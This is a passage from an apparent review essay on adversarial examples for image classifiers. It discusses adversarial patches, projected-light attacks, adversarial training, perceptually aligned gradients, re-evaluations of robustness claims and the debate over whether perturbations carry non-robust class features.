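An object detector is also a neural network, and the attack may have fooled it in the same way as the classifiers. A box labelled "padlock" could mean that the perturbation contains a faint padlock, or that it transfers to detectors. The attack didn't use the detector, so the pattern wasn't made specifically for it, but ordinary transfer is still possible. Wang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that their perturbations carry information about the target that another type of network can use, but not that the perturbations depict the target.

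### Patches that replace part of the picture

If the attacker doesn't need to hide the change, the pattern can be much stronger. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced a small area of the image with a patch that could take any colours. They trained one patch on five ImageNet networks at once and printed it. VGG16 classified a table with a banana and a notebook on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the patch to the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

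The patch p maximises the average of log Pr(toaster | A(p, x, l, t)), where A is photograph x with the patch, transformed by t, pasted at location l. The average is over random photographs, locations, rotations and sizes.

Sources disagree about how much the patch looks like a toaster. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, write that Brown and colleagues' patches resemble their target class "to some extent". The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says the patch does not look like a real object. Both can be true if the patch has toaster-like features but does not form a coherent toaster.

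The patch can't work only because it resembles a toaster, since it fooled the networks far more often than a same-sized picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to find the most salient object, because each training photograph has only one correct label, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. They also made patches constrained to resemble a tie-dye peace sign, which kept much of their effectiveness but had to be larger. According to Karmon and colleagues, a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to work as well as an ordinary one covering 10%.

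Karmon and colleagues made much smaller patches, 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, or about 2% of the area. They placed them away from the main object and attacked Inception-v3 by raising the target class's logit and lowering the source class's. When they computed a patch for one photograph and one position, the network gave the target label in 91% of trials and any wrong label, including the target, in 98%.

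When these single-image patches were shifted by one pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. A picture of a volcano would still show a volcano after that shift, so the patches must have depended on exactly how their pixels lined up with the network's filters and the surrounding photograph. The patches also failed when moved to another photograph, unless a border of the original photograph moved with them.

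Karmon and colleagues then trained patches for 14 target classes on 100 photographs, choosing a random photograph and position at each step. Many of the patches contained "prominent features of the target class like fur, eyes and global shape". These features were clearest when the patches had to stay within the normal range of pixel values. Patches with this limit made the target the top label in 74.1% of tests on new photographs, compared with 89% for patches without it.

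So a small patch, like a perturbation of the whole image, is more likely to depict its target if it has to work on many photographs. But the patches that Karmon and colleagues made were specific to the network they were trained on, so recognisable target features do not guarantee transfer.

Some targets were also harder to fit into a small patch. On images of bananas, the success rate was 98% for the target "baseball" but only 6% for "volcano". Karmon and colleagues suggest that a baseball can be recognised from local detail, whereas recognising a volcano depends on the layout of the whole scene.

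They also questioned whether patches work by being salient. When they changed an attacked image step by step until the network gave the original label again, many of the changes fell outside the patch, and sometimes the patch hardly changed. But this only shows where small changes restore the label most easily. Removing the patch would restore the original photograph, so the patch caused the error. A very strong patch may be hard to weaken with small changes, so strengthening the original object may be easier.

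### How position, angle and light shape the pattern

Training over random positions removes patterns that work only when every pixel is in the right place. If a pattern consists of light and dark stripes, each one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel swaps light and dark, so the shifted pattern has a correlation of −1 with the original. If the stripes are 16 pixels wide, the same shift changes only one pixel in 16, and the correlation is 0.875. Averaging the gradient over many positions therefore tends to keep broad shapes, or fine textures that work wherever they fall.

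Rotation and scaling have similar effects. A pattern that must work at several sizes can't depend on detail that disappears when it shrinks, and one that must work at several angles can't depend on exact directions. This tolerance is limited to the range of sizes and angles used in training. Brown and colleagues advise keeping their printed patch within 20 degrees of upright, so its orientation still matters.

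Lighting mostly changes brightness and colour over large areas. Strong contrasts survive this better than differences of one or two levels, which camera noise can hide. Kurakin and colleagues had already fooled classifiers with printed adversarial images when *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) stated that ordinary perturbations lose their effect under different camera angles, rotations and lighting, so the claim is too strong as a general rule. The paper presents averaging over such changes as the remedy. Brown and colleagues did not vary the lighting in training, yet their patch worked when printed, probably partly because of its strong colours.

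### Patterns made of projected light

An attack that works through a camera doesn't always produce a recognisable image of its target. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) used a projector to cast faint patterns onto real objects and photographed them from different angles. They first built a computer model of each scene from 18 viewpoints. The model predicts how any projected pattern would look to the camera, which let them compute gradients through the whole process. Starting from plain grey light, they optimised one pattern to fool Inception-v3, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt V2 (a newer convolutional network) from all 18 viewpoints.

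The untargeted attack only lowers the logit of the true class, while the targeted attack raises the probability of the target. Han and colleagues tested both from 20 new viewpoints per object:

| Object | Untargeted success | Target | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey | 91.11% | Sweatshirt | 55.56% |
| Envelope | 76.11% | File | 28.33% |
| Water jug | 73.33% | Coffeepot | 17.78% |
| Wardrobe | 70.56% | Barrel | 18.33% |
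| Hair spray | 63.33% | Cocktail shaker | 40.00% |
| Average | 74.89% | | 32.00% |

The targeted and untargeted patterns were almost equally visible. Both changed the colours in the camera image by an average of about 1.6 on a scale designed to match human perception. The gap in success is therefore not due to the targeted pattern being fainter.

The untargeted success rates may be somewhat inflated. Han and colleagues define the true label as the one a classifier gives from most viewpoints, and they note that a clock may be labeled a "wall clock" from one angle and an "analog clock" from another. Such a switch would count as an untargeted success even if the pattern had no effect, but it would rarely produce the chosen target label.

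Han and colleagues attribute failed targeted attacks to large visual differences between the object and the target. For example, none of the methods they tested could reliably get a teddy bear classified as "sunscreen". The change from jersey to sweatshirt was easy, which fits this explanation. But the change from water jug to coffeepot had the lowest success rate of the five, even though the two look fairly similar.

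Using more viewpoints in the optimisation helped the targeted attack more than the untargeted one. On three other scenes, increasing the number of viewpoints from one to 18 raised untargeted success from 50.74% to 90.93% and targeted success from 10.18% to 51.48%. The patterns also became slightly more visible, which may explain a small part of the improvement.

Han and colleagues describe their patterns as "view-invariant noise" and report no target features in them. A likely reason is that the projected light is faint and can't cover an object as a printed patch can. The projected pattern also has to work on only one object, though from different viewpoints, so it can rely on that object's details, whereas the toaster patch and the patches with fur and eyes had to work on many different photographs. Projecting a single pattern onto many different objects would help show whether the variety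 of objects or the strength of the pattern matters more.

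## Why do adversarially trained classifiers give recognisable patterns?

Most of the recognisable patterns described so far came from attacks that had to work on many photographs, networks or positions at once. On an adversarially trained classifier, a plain gradient attack on a single photograph is enough to produce one.

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed every image as harmfully as the budget allows:

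min over θ of the average, over training images (x, y), of [ max over δ of J(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the size of δ at most ε

Training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of images, the training program keeps the weights fixed and approximates the maximum with an untargeted attack, usually projected gradient descent. It then keeps the attacked images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them, using the correct labels.

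Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with seven attack steps per batch and an L2 budget of 3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, that budget changes each colour value by about 2 levels out of 255. The seven steps mean that training takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training. The classifier labelled only 45% of images correctly.

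### Pictures with large budgets

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on test images with budgets far above those used in training. The attacked images looked like noisy versions of the originals when the network was standard, but when it was adversarially trained they had clear features of another class, and a person could often mistake them for that class. Gradually blending an original into its attacked version gave a smooth and plausible transition.

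Santurkar and colleagues then ran targeted attacks, and one starting photograph could be turned towards several different classes. The table compares the L2 budgets. The last column spreads the picture's budget evenly over all the pixel values:

| Pictures | Budget in training | Budget for the picture | Change per value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.314 | 4.7 | 22 |
| Animal groups from ImageNet, untargeted | 1 | 40 | 26 |
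| Animal groups from ImageNet, targeted | 3.5 | 300 | 197 |
| All of ImageNet, images generated from a blurry seed | 3 | 40 | 26 |

A budget of 300 barely limits the changes, since turning every value of a mid-grey image fully black or white uses only 194. The resulting pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because anyone can see the change and many people would agree with the new label.

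Santurkar and colleagues generated images by drawing a random seed from a normal distribution fitted to shrunken photographs of the target class, then taking 60 attack steps towards that class. The seed already has typical colours and a rough layout, so not everything in the picture comes from the classifier.

On ImageNet, the images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. This score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between models, so the score probably overstates their quality. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, lower is better, and the images scored 36.0 compared with 7.4 for BigGAN.

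The same method edits images. Using classifiers trained on only two kinds of picture and an attack budget of 60, it gave horses stripes and turned apples into oranges and summer scenes into winter ones. It also filled in missing patches and turned rough sketches of animals into realistic-looking images.

A robust classifier can give a clear picture of something other than the target object, if that thing helps distinguish the classes in the training images. When Santurkar and colleagues trained the horse and zebra classifier with an L-infinity budget instead of an L2 budget, the attack towards "horse" did not produce convincing horses. The classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky.

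### The target or the nearest confusion

An untargeted attack on a robust classifier can make a class as recognisable in the image as a targeted attack can, but which class appears depends on which classes the classifier confuses. As with a linear classifier, each step pushes the image mainly towards the most likely wrong class, and that class's share of the push grows with each step.

Robust classifiers also assign more probability to the wrong classes before an attack begins. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports typical confidences of 60% to 70% for robust networks on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, and often 95% or more for standard networks. At 65% confidence, the wrong classes share the other 35%, so an untargeted attack has a competing class to move towards from its first step.

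The effect of untargeted attacks is easy to see in the published pictures because Tsipras and colleagues merged ImageNet's classes into a few broad groups, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. An untargeted attack therefore always pushed the image towards a visibly different kind of animal. With all 1,000 classes, an attack on a picture of a sled dog would probably push it towards another class of sled dog, and a person might not notice the change. A targeted attack avoids this problem because the attacker can pick a very different class.

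### What adversarial training removes

A two-class linear classifier again shows the mechanism. Let s be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so that the margin s(w · x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore penalises weight on every pixel at the same rate, ε per unit of absolute weight.

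Suppose a pixel's average brightness is *a* above the midpoint in one class and *a* below it in the other. Each unit of weight on the pixel raises the average margin by *a*, but an attack can lower it by ε, so the weight helps only if *a* is greater than ε. With ε = 0.2, a pixel with *a* = 0.3 adds a net 0.1 to the margin per unit of weight, while one with *a* = 0.05 subtracts 0.15. This calculation ignores that difficult images influence training more, but it explains why the noisy border around the 3s and 7s should disappear. Its pixels hardly differ between the classes, so any weight on them reduces the average margin under attack.

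Tsipras and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s with a perturbation budget of 0.2. The standard classifier used even pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when the classifier could use only the well-correlated pixels. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness. Adversarial training therefore removes some features that help classification slightly. Researchers call these non-robust features, and call the ones it keeps robust features.

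For a deep network, the worst small perturbation with L2 norm ε raises the loss by about ε times the length of the input gradient. Adversarial training with a small budget therefore acts much like a penalty on that length. Every component of the gradient adds to the penalty, and only those that improve classification have a benefit to offset it.

Ordinary training has no such penalty, so a classifier can have large gradients in directions that no training image tests but an attack during training would. The earlier example of adding an unnatural pattern to a linear template showed this. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a similar result for deep networks, that one can alter their gradients arbitrarily without changing their accuracy or loss.

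Tsipras and colleagues had a different explanation, which was that people are insensitive to small changes in pixel values, so a classifier that learns to ignore such changes should become more like human vision. This plausibly explains what disappears from the gradient, but not why what remains should look like a dog.

### Changes that leave the set of natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) try to explain the remaining part in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* "Perceptually aligned" gradients are ones that people can recognise. Natural photographs are a tiny part of all possible pixel grids, and Srinivas et al. assume that they form a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions. Some small changes to a photograph, such as lengthening a dog's ear, keep it on this surface. Most changes, including nearly all random noise, move it off.

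The gradient of a class score f has a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. For small random noise u with variance σ², the average of (f(x + u) − f(x))² is about σ² times the squared length of the gradient. If the noise includes only directions at right angles to the surface, the average is about σ² times the squared length of the off-surface part. The off-surface share of the classifier's sensitivity to small noise is therefore the off-surface share of the gradient's squared length.

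This equivalence is the paper's first theorem. It doesn't explain the pictures by itself, because it describes one quantity in two ways. The explanation comes from the gradient penalty, which splits into two parts by Pythagoras's theorem:

loss + λ · (on-surface gradient)² + λ · (off-surface gradient)²

The training images all lie on the surface, so the classifier can remove its off-surface gradient without losing accuracy, but it needs the on-surface gradient to tell dogs from cats. As λ grows, the off-surface gradient should therefore disappear first. The penalty and the surface are parts of the same explanation, although some researchers present them separately.

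Srinivas and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 networks with a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing or adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random starts. They estimated the surface using an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then measured how much each classifier's output changed under noise along the surface and off it.

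With little or no regularisation, the classifiers were more sensitive off the surface than along it. Stronger regularisation reduced the off-surface sensitivity, and at first it barely changed sensitivity along the surface. At still higher strengths, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The same sequence occurred with all three training methods.

They also measured how recognisable the gradients were by comparing each one with the score of a diffusion model, which generates images by repeatedly denoising noise. The score is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. The similarity between the two rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. The gradients of very robust and inaccurate classifiers were unrecognisable again, on both CIFAR-10 and a small-image version of ImageNet.

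This peak is good evidence for the explanation, because there would be no peak if more robustness always gave clearer pictures. But the measurements are indirect. The autoencoder only estimates the surface, and the similarity measure uses AlexNet's features in place of human judgement. Srinivas and colleagues also say they have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way.

A gradient that lies on the surface of natural images doesn't necessarily show the object, because a change to the background can look natural too. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the part of an image that carries information about the label from the "distractor" part, which doesn't. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradient has no distractor part. To test real classifiers, they added a letter A to MNIST digits as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter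 than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much greater for an adversarially trained network. The blue sky in the horse pictures fits this account, because sky is not a distractor if it helps to predict the label.

The theorem covers only tiny changes around one image, while the large pictures take dozens or hundreds of steps. Each step needs a recognisable gradient at an image the attack has already altered. The theory doesn't establish how far from real photographs gradients should remain recognisable.

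### Smoothing without an attack in training

A classifier can give recognisable patterns without adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues built a smoothed classifier by taking a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, and averaging its output over noisy copies of each image. They then ran a targeted attack for 300 steps with an L2 budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The resulting images resembled the target class about as clearly as those from an adversarially trained network.

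Randomised smoothing comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two highest average probabilities are p₁ and p₂, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the label, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.53. The pictures used a budget about 75 times as large.

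At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the attack produced features of the target scattered around the image, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce one coherent object. This is probably because heavy noise hides small details, so only large structures still affect the average output.

Kaur and colleagues also tried a smoothed network that had been adversarially trained. Earlier work had found its guaranteed accuracy to be much better, but its pictures were not noticeably clearer. Past a certain point, then, picture quality is a poor guide to how robust a classifier is.

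### Training for recognisable gradients

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) reversed the experiment by training classifiers to have recognisable gradients, without showing them any attacked images, and then measuring their robustness. For each class, the training loss added 1 minus the cosine similarity between the classifier's input gradient and a chosen "correct" gradient.

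Nobody knows the correct gradient, so researchers tried several substitutes. The simplest is the direction from the training image towards the average image of the target class. A more principled one is a diffusion model's score for images of the target class minus its score for images in general. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of the log probability of the target class given the image.

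The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer:

| Network and training | No attack | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion gradients | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
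| ResNet-18, adversarial (L2) | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Transformer, class averages | 78.98% | 13.73% | 0.17% |
| Transformer, diffusion gradients | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| Transformer, adversarial (L2) | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

Training with diffusion gradients made both networks far more robust than ordinary training did, and the transformer did better with it than with adversarial training. Giving the extra term more weight made the ResNet more robust and its gradients more recognisable.

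Ganz and colleagues conclude that recognisable gradients imply robustness, but their results may show only that their way of producing such gradients also produces robustness. The cosine term penalises every part of the gradient that points away from the chosen direction, including the fine-grained parts that adversarial training removes. A classifier that got recognisable gradients another way could keep weaknesses that their method would have reduced.

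### The multi-resolution ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) present a defence and aim to support what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable to people.

Their classifier receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It also collects predictions from many layers of the network. They found that an attack on the final output raises the target's probability only in the last few layers, while earlier layers still respond to the original object. Their method for combining layers, CrossMax, normalises the predictions and then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class, so that errors in one or two layers can't determine the result.

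Attacks on this classifier produced recognisable images of the target. The best versions without adversarial training were about 72% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8 levels. The CIFAR-100 result was higher than the best published at the time.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that much of this robustness came from gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist close by but the gradient doesn't lead to them. The random changes made the loss extremely spiky, and CrossMax hid useful gradients. They worked around both problems step by step, on 100 test images per dataset:

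| Attack, each row adding to the one above from the third row on | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, different loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

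An early version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its code mistakenly measured each attack round's change to the image from the previous round's output. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that 20 rounds could therefore change a pixel by 160 levels instead of 8. The table gives the corrected results.

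Fort reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier. This is consistent with the table, because Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the version that the public code produces and did not test the larger ensemble behind the 72% figure, which was not public. Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the classifier, because a lecture audience chose the same wrong labels for two attacked images. Two examples can't show how often this happens, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues could interpret only some of their perturbations, such as one from "cat" to "dog".

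The hypothesis therefore fails as a general rule. A picture made from a blank image, with no limit on the size of the change, shows where the gradient leads over many steps. But robustness requires that no small change to any photograph fools the classifier, including changes that the gradient doesn't reveal. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also combined interpretable perturbations with low robustness.

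Even adversarially trained networks can have recognisable gradients without being highly robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports such gradients in networks trained with small perturbation budgets, which were about as accurate as standard networks. Unrecognisable gradients don't prove weakness either, since Srinivas and colleagues found them in very robust classifiers at the far end of their range. Pictures can suggest which classifiers are worth testing, but establishing robustness requires strong attacks designed for the particular classifier or a mathematical guarantee.

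### Recognisable images from standard networks

If recognisable gradients don't require much robustness, standard networks might contain similar patterns that a plain attack misses. The ostrich-like shapes that Akhtar and colleagues got from VGG-16 already suggested this. Fort and Whitaker (2025) gave stronger evidence in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, producing coherent pictures of volcanoes, winter streets and other scenes from standard CLIP models, which are trained to match images with text.

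The method searches for an image whose CLIP representation is as similar as possible to that of a text description. This is a targeted attack with the description as the target and no limit on the size of the perturbation. The method represents the image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 and adjusts all the layers together, rather than adjusting the pixels directly.

This sum can still produce any image, because the finest layer alone can, but it changes which image the search reaches first. In each colour channel, the gradient for the 1-by-1 layer is the sum of the gradients of all 50,176 pixels. If brightening every pixel helps slightly, those small effects add up to a large step, whereas gradients that alternate between plus and minus from one pixel to the next cancel out. Broad structures therefore grow much faster than fine noise.

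Fort and Whitaker also shift the image randomly by up to 56 pixels, add noise, and average the gradient over 32 altered copies and three CLIP models. In their comparison, adjusting the pixels directly produced noise, adding the random changes and extra models produced some structure, and adding the layers produced a coherent picture. One CLIP model was enough, though some models worked badly for no obvious reason.

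The search method contributes to the result, since it favours the smooth, large-scale structure of real photographs. But this bias can't produce a volcano by itself, so the information about what a volcano looks like has to come from CLIP, which had no adversarial training.

Standard networks also seem to respond to recognisable patterns, but their gradients contain so much else that a plain attack rarely shows them. Adversarial training reduces this other content, while Fort and Whitaker's method leaves the network unchanged and filters the search. Santurkar and colleagues' earlier claim that only robust classifiers show another class's features under attack therefore now seems too strong.

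Robust classifiers are still useful when researchers want to follow the gradient directly. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses one to steer a diffusion model towards a class, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* does the same with a flow model, another kind of image generator. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find natural-looking changes that alter a classifier's decision, and gives the off-surface explanation as the reason for choosing these networks.

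A standard network confidently assigns both recognisable pictures and apparent noise to the same class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* studies the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9, and relates the set's number of dimensions to the network's robust accuracy. This avoids the main weakness of judging a network by a few attractive pictures, which is that the judgement depends on which images a particular search happens to find.

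## How can a perturbation that looks like noise carry class information?

A perturbation that looks like noise to people can still contain information about a class, and another network can learn the class from it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this by training a classifier on images that had been perturbed toward a target class and labelled as that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but the classifier then labelled many ordinary images correctly.

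Their explanation relies on a more exact definition of robust and non-robust features. A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the dataset is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero.
- A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero when an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y · f(x + δ) as low as possible.
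- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero.

Suppose the average is 0.8 for an animal's outline and 0.3 for a fine texture in its fur, and an attacker can lower either by 0.5. The outline's average stays positive at 0.3, so the outline is robust. The texture's average drops to −0.2, so the texture points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use both the outline and the texture if both improve accuracy.

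These definitions do not depend on what people can see. Non-robust features are still usually hard to see, because a change too small to notice is enough to reverse them.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 had five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and run a targeted attack on the ResNet-50, with 100 steps and an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, this changes each colour value by about 2.3 levels out of 255.
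3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
5. Test the new classifier on clean images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In one version, they drew each image's target at random from the ten classes. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so they labeled every bird "cat" and every deer "dog". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups of animals.

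| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 classes are dogs. If the test set kept those proportions, labelling every photograph "dog" would be right 58% of the time.

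The shifted version is the stricter test because a classifier that relies on the visible objects will learn the wrong answers. With random targets, a new classifier could learn the correct rule from a small change in a visible feature, as shown by an example adapted from Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Suppose a robust feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. Half the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, and the same is true of those labelled "dog", so the feature's average is 0 for both labels before the attack. Afterwards it is +0.1 for "cat" and −0.1 for "dog".

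With shifted targets, every cat is labeled "dog" and has a feature value of 0.9, while every dog is labeled "cat" and has a feature value of −0.9. A classifier that learned from this feature would misclassify every clean image.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much such traces contribute by training a new linear classifier on only ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. The new classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% with random targets but only 6.81% with shifted targets, which is worse than guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but this seems to be the ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so visible features could explain a larger share of the random-target result than Goh's comparison suggests. A deep network might also extract more from these features than a linear classifier can.

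The shifted result is therefore the better evidence. The new classifier gave 43.7% of clean images their true label and 16.2% the shifted label, so it relied more on what the perturbations had added than on the visible objects. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the new classifier gave 5.8% of clean images their true label and 65.5% the shifted label. An adversarially trained network ignores most non-robust features, so an attack on it adds few of them, and the new classifier mostly learned to match the visible objects to the shifted labels, such as calling birds "cats".

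So a perturbation can contain information about cats even if a person sees only noise in it. In the shifted version, changes of about two levels were the only thing that connected the training images with the right classes.

### Who chooses the label?

The experiment needs targeted attacks because the researchers have to control how the new labels relate to the visible objects. An untargeted attack does not specify the new class, which tends to be similar to the original. Many cats would be labelled "dog", and the features cats share with dogs could then help a new classifier recognise real dogs, even if the perturbations contained nothing useful.

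*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows how much a network can learn from another network's wrong labels. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the training set, then kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the first network might, for example, label a horse on grass a "frog", from which the second network would learn to associate green with frogs.

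Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs, and that the perturbations aren't necessary. This is a good objection to an untargeted version of the experiment, but in the shifted version the true class alone determines the new label, so the attacked network can pass on information only through the perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues also accept the word "distillation" if it means passing on features, which is what they had proposed. The new classifier did well on clean images, so the features it learned must be useful there.

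*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up to the averaging study, offers another partial explanation. It argues that the perturbations contain faint features that people could recognise, and that these match the new labels. Goh's result makes this plausible for random targets. With shifted targets, a faint cat would have to compete with a bird at full contrast, which it could do only if the network treats the faint version as a separate clue. The paper doesn't measure how much of the accuracy this explanation could account for.

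Non-robust features may also be of little use outside classification. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used a related method to make one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones. They trained several kinds of network on each set, then tested how well a linear classifier could use what each network had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, ordinary training with labels on the non-robust images gave 64.5% of the accuracy that natural images gave, but a diffusion model, which learns without labels, gave only 14.1%. With the robust images, the figures were 88.0% for training with labels and 86.1% for the diffusion model.

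Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for supervised training rather than real features of the objects. But they extracted these features from supervised classifiers, which probably gave supervised training an advantage. Their results narrow the sense in which the features are "useful", but they don't contradict the relabelling experiment, because a shortcut to the correct label is still class information.

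### Perturbations that teach nothing

An attack can also succeed without adding any class information that another network can learn. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes such perturbations for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Each step of the attack lowered this network's loss for the target class and the average loss of ten other ResNet-18s for the true class. This removed changes that would also have moved the other networks towards the target class.

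Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a freshly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted targets. The L-infinity budget was 8 levels and the L2 budget was 2.5, five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used:

| Attack | Targeted success on the attacked network | Targeted success on a new network | Retrained classifier gives the true label | Retrained classifier gives the shifted label |
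|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both kinds of attack almost always fooled the network they were made for, but a new classifier learned much about the true classes only from the standard perturbations. A high success rate is therefore not evidence that a perturbation contains features of its target. Even with the standard L-infinity attack, the retrained classifier's predictions followed the visible objects more often than the perturbations, so the preference that Ilyas and colleagues found depends on the attack.

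These results also count against distillation as a complete explanation. Nakkiran's images matched the attacked network's outputs about as well as the standard ones did, yet a new classifier trained on them learned hardly anything about the true classes.

Nakkiran calls such perturbations "bugs", meaning faults of one classifier rather than features of the data. In a second example, which shows how a fault can arise, the images were all black (−1) or all white (+1) with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had memorised nearly all of its 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could reverse almost any answer. Stopping the training after one pass gave a robust classifier.

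Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claim that such features exist and that standard attacks use them, so removing the faults would not make classifiers robust. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five types of network on the shifted dataset, and the types that learned most from it were also fooled most often by perturbations from the ResNet-50. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they hardly transfer and networks learn almost nothing from them.

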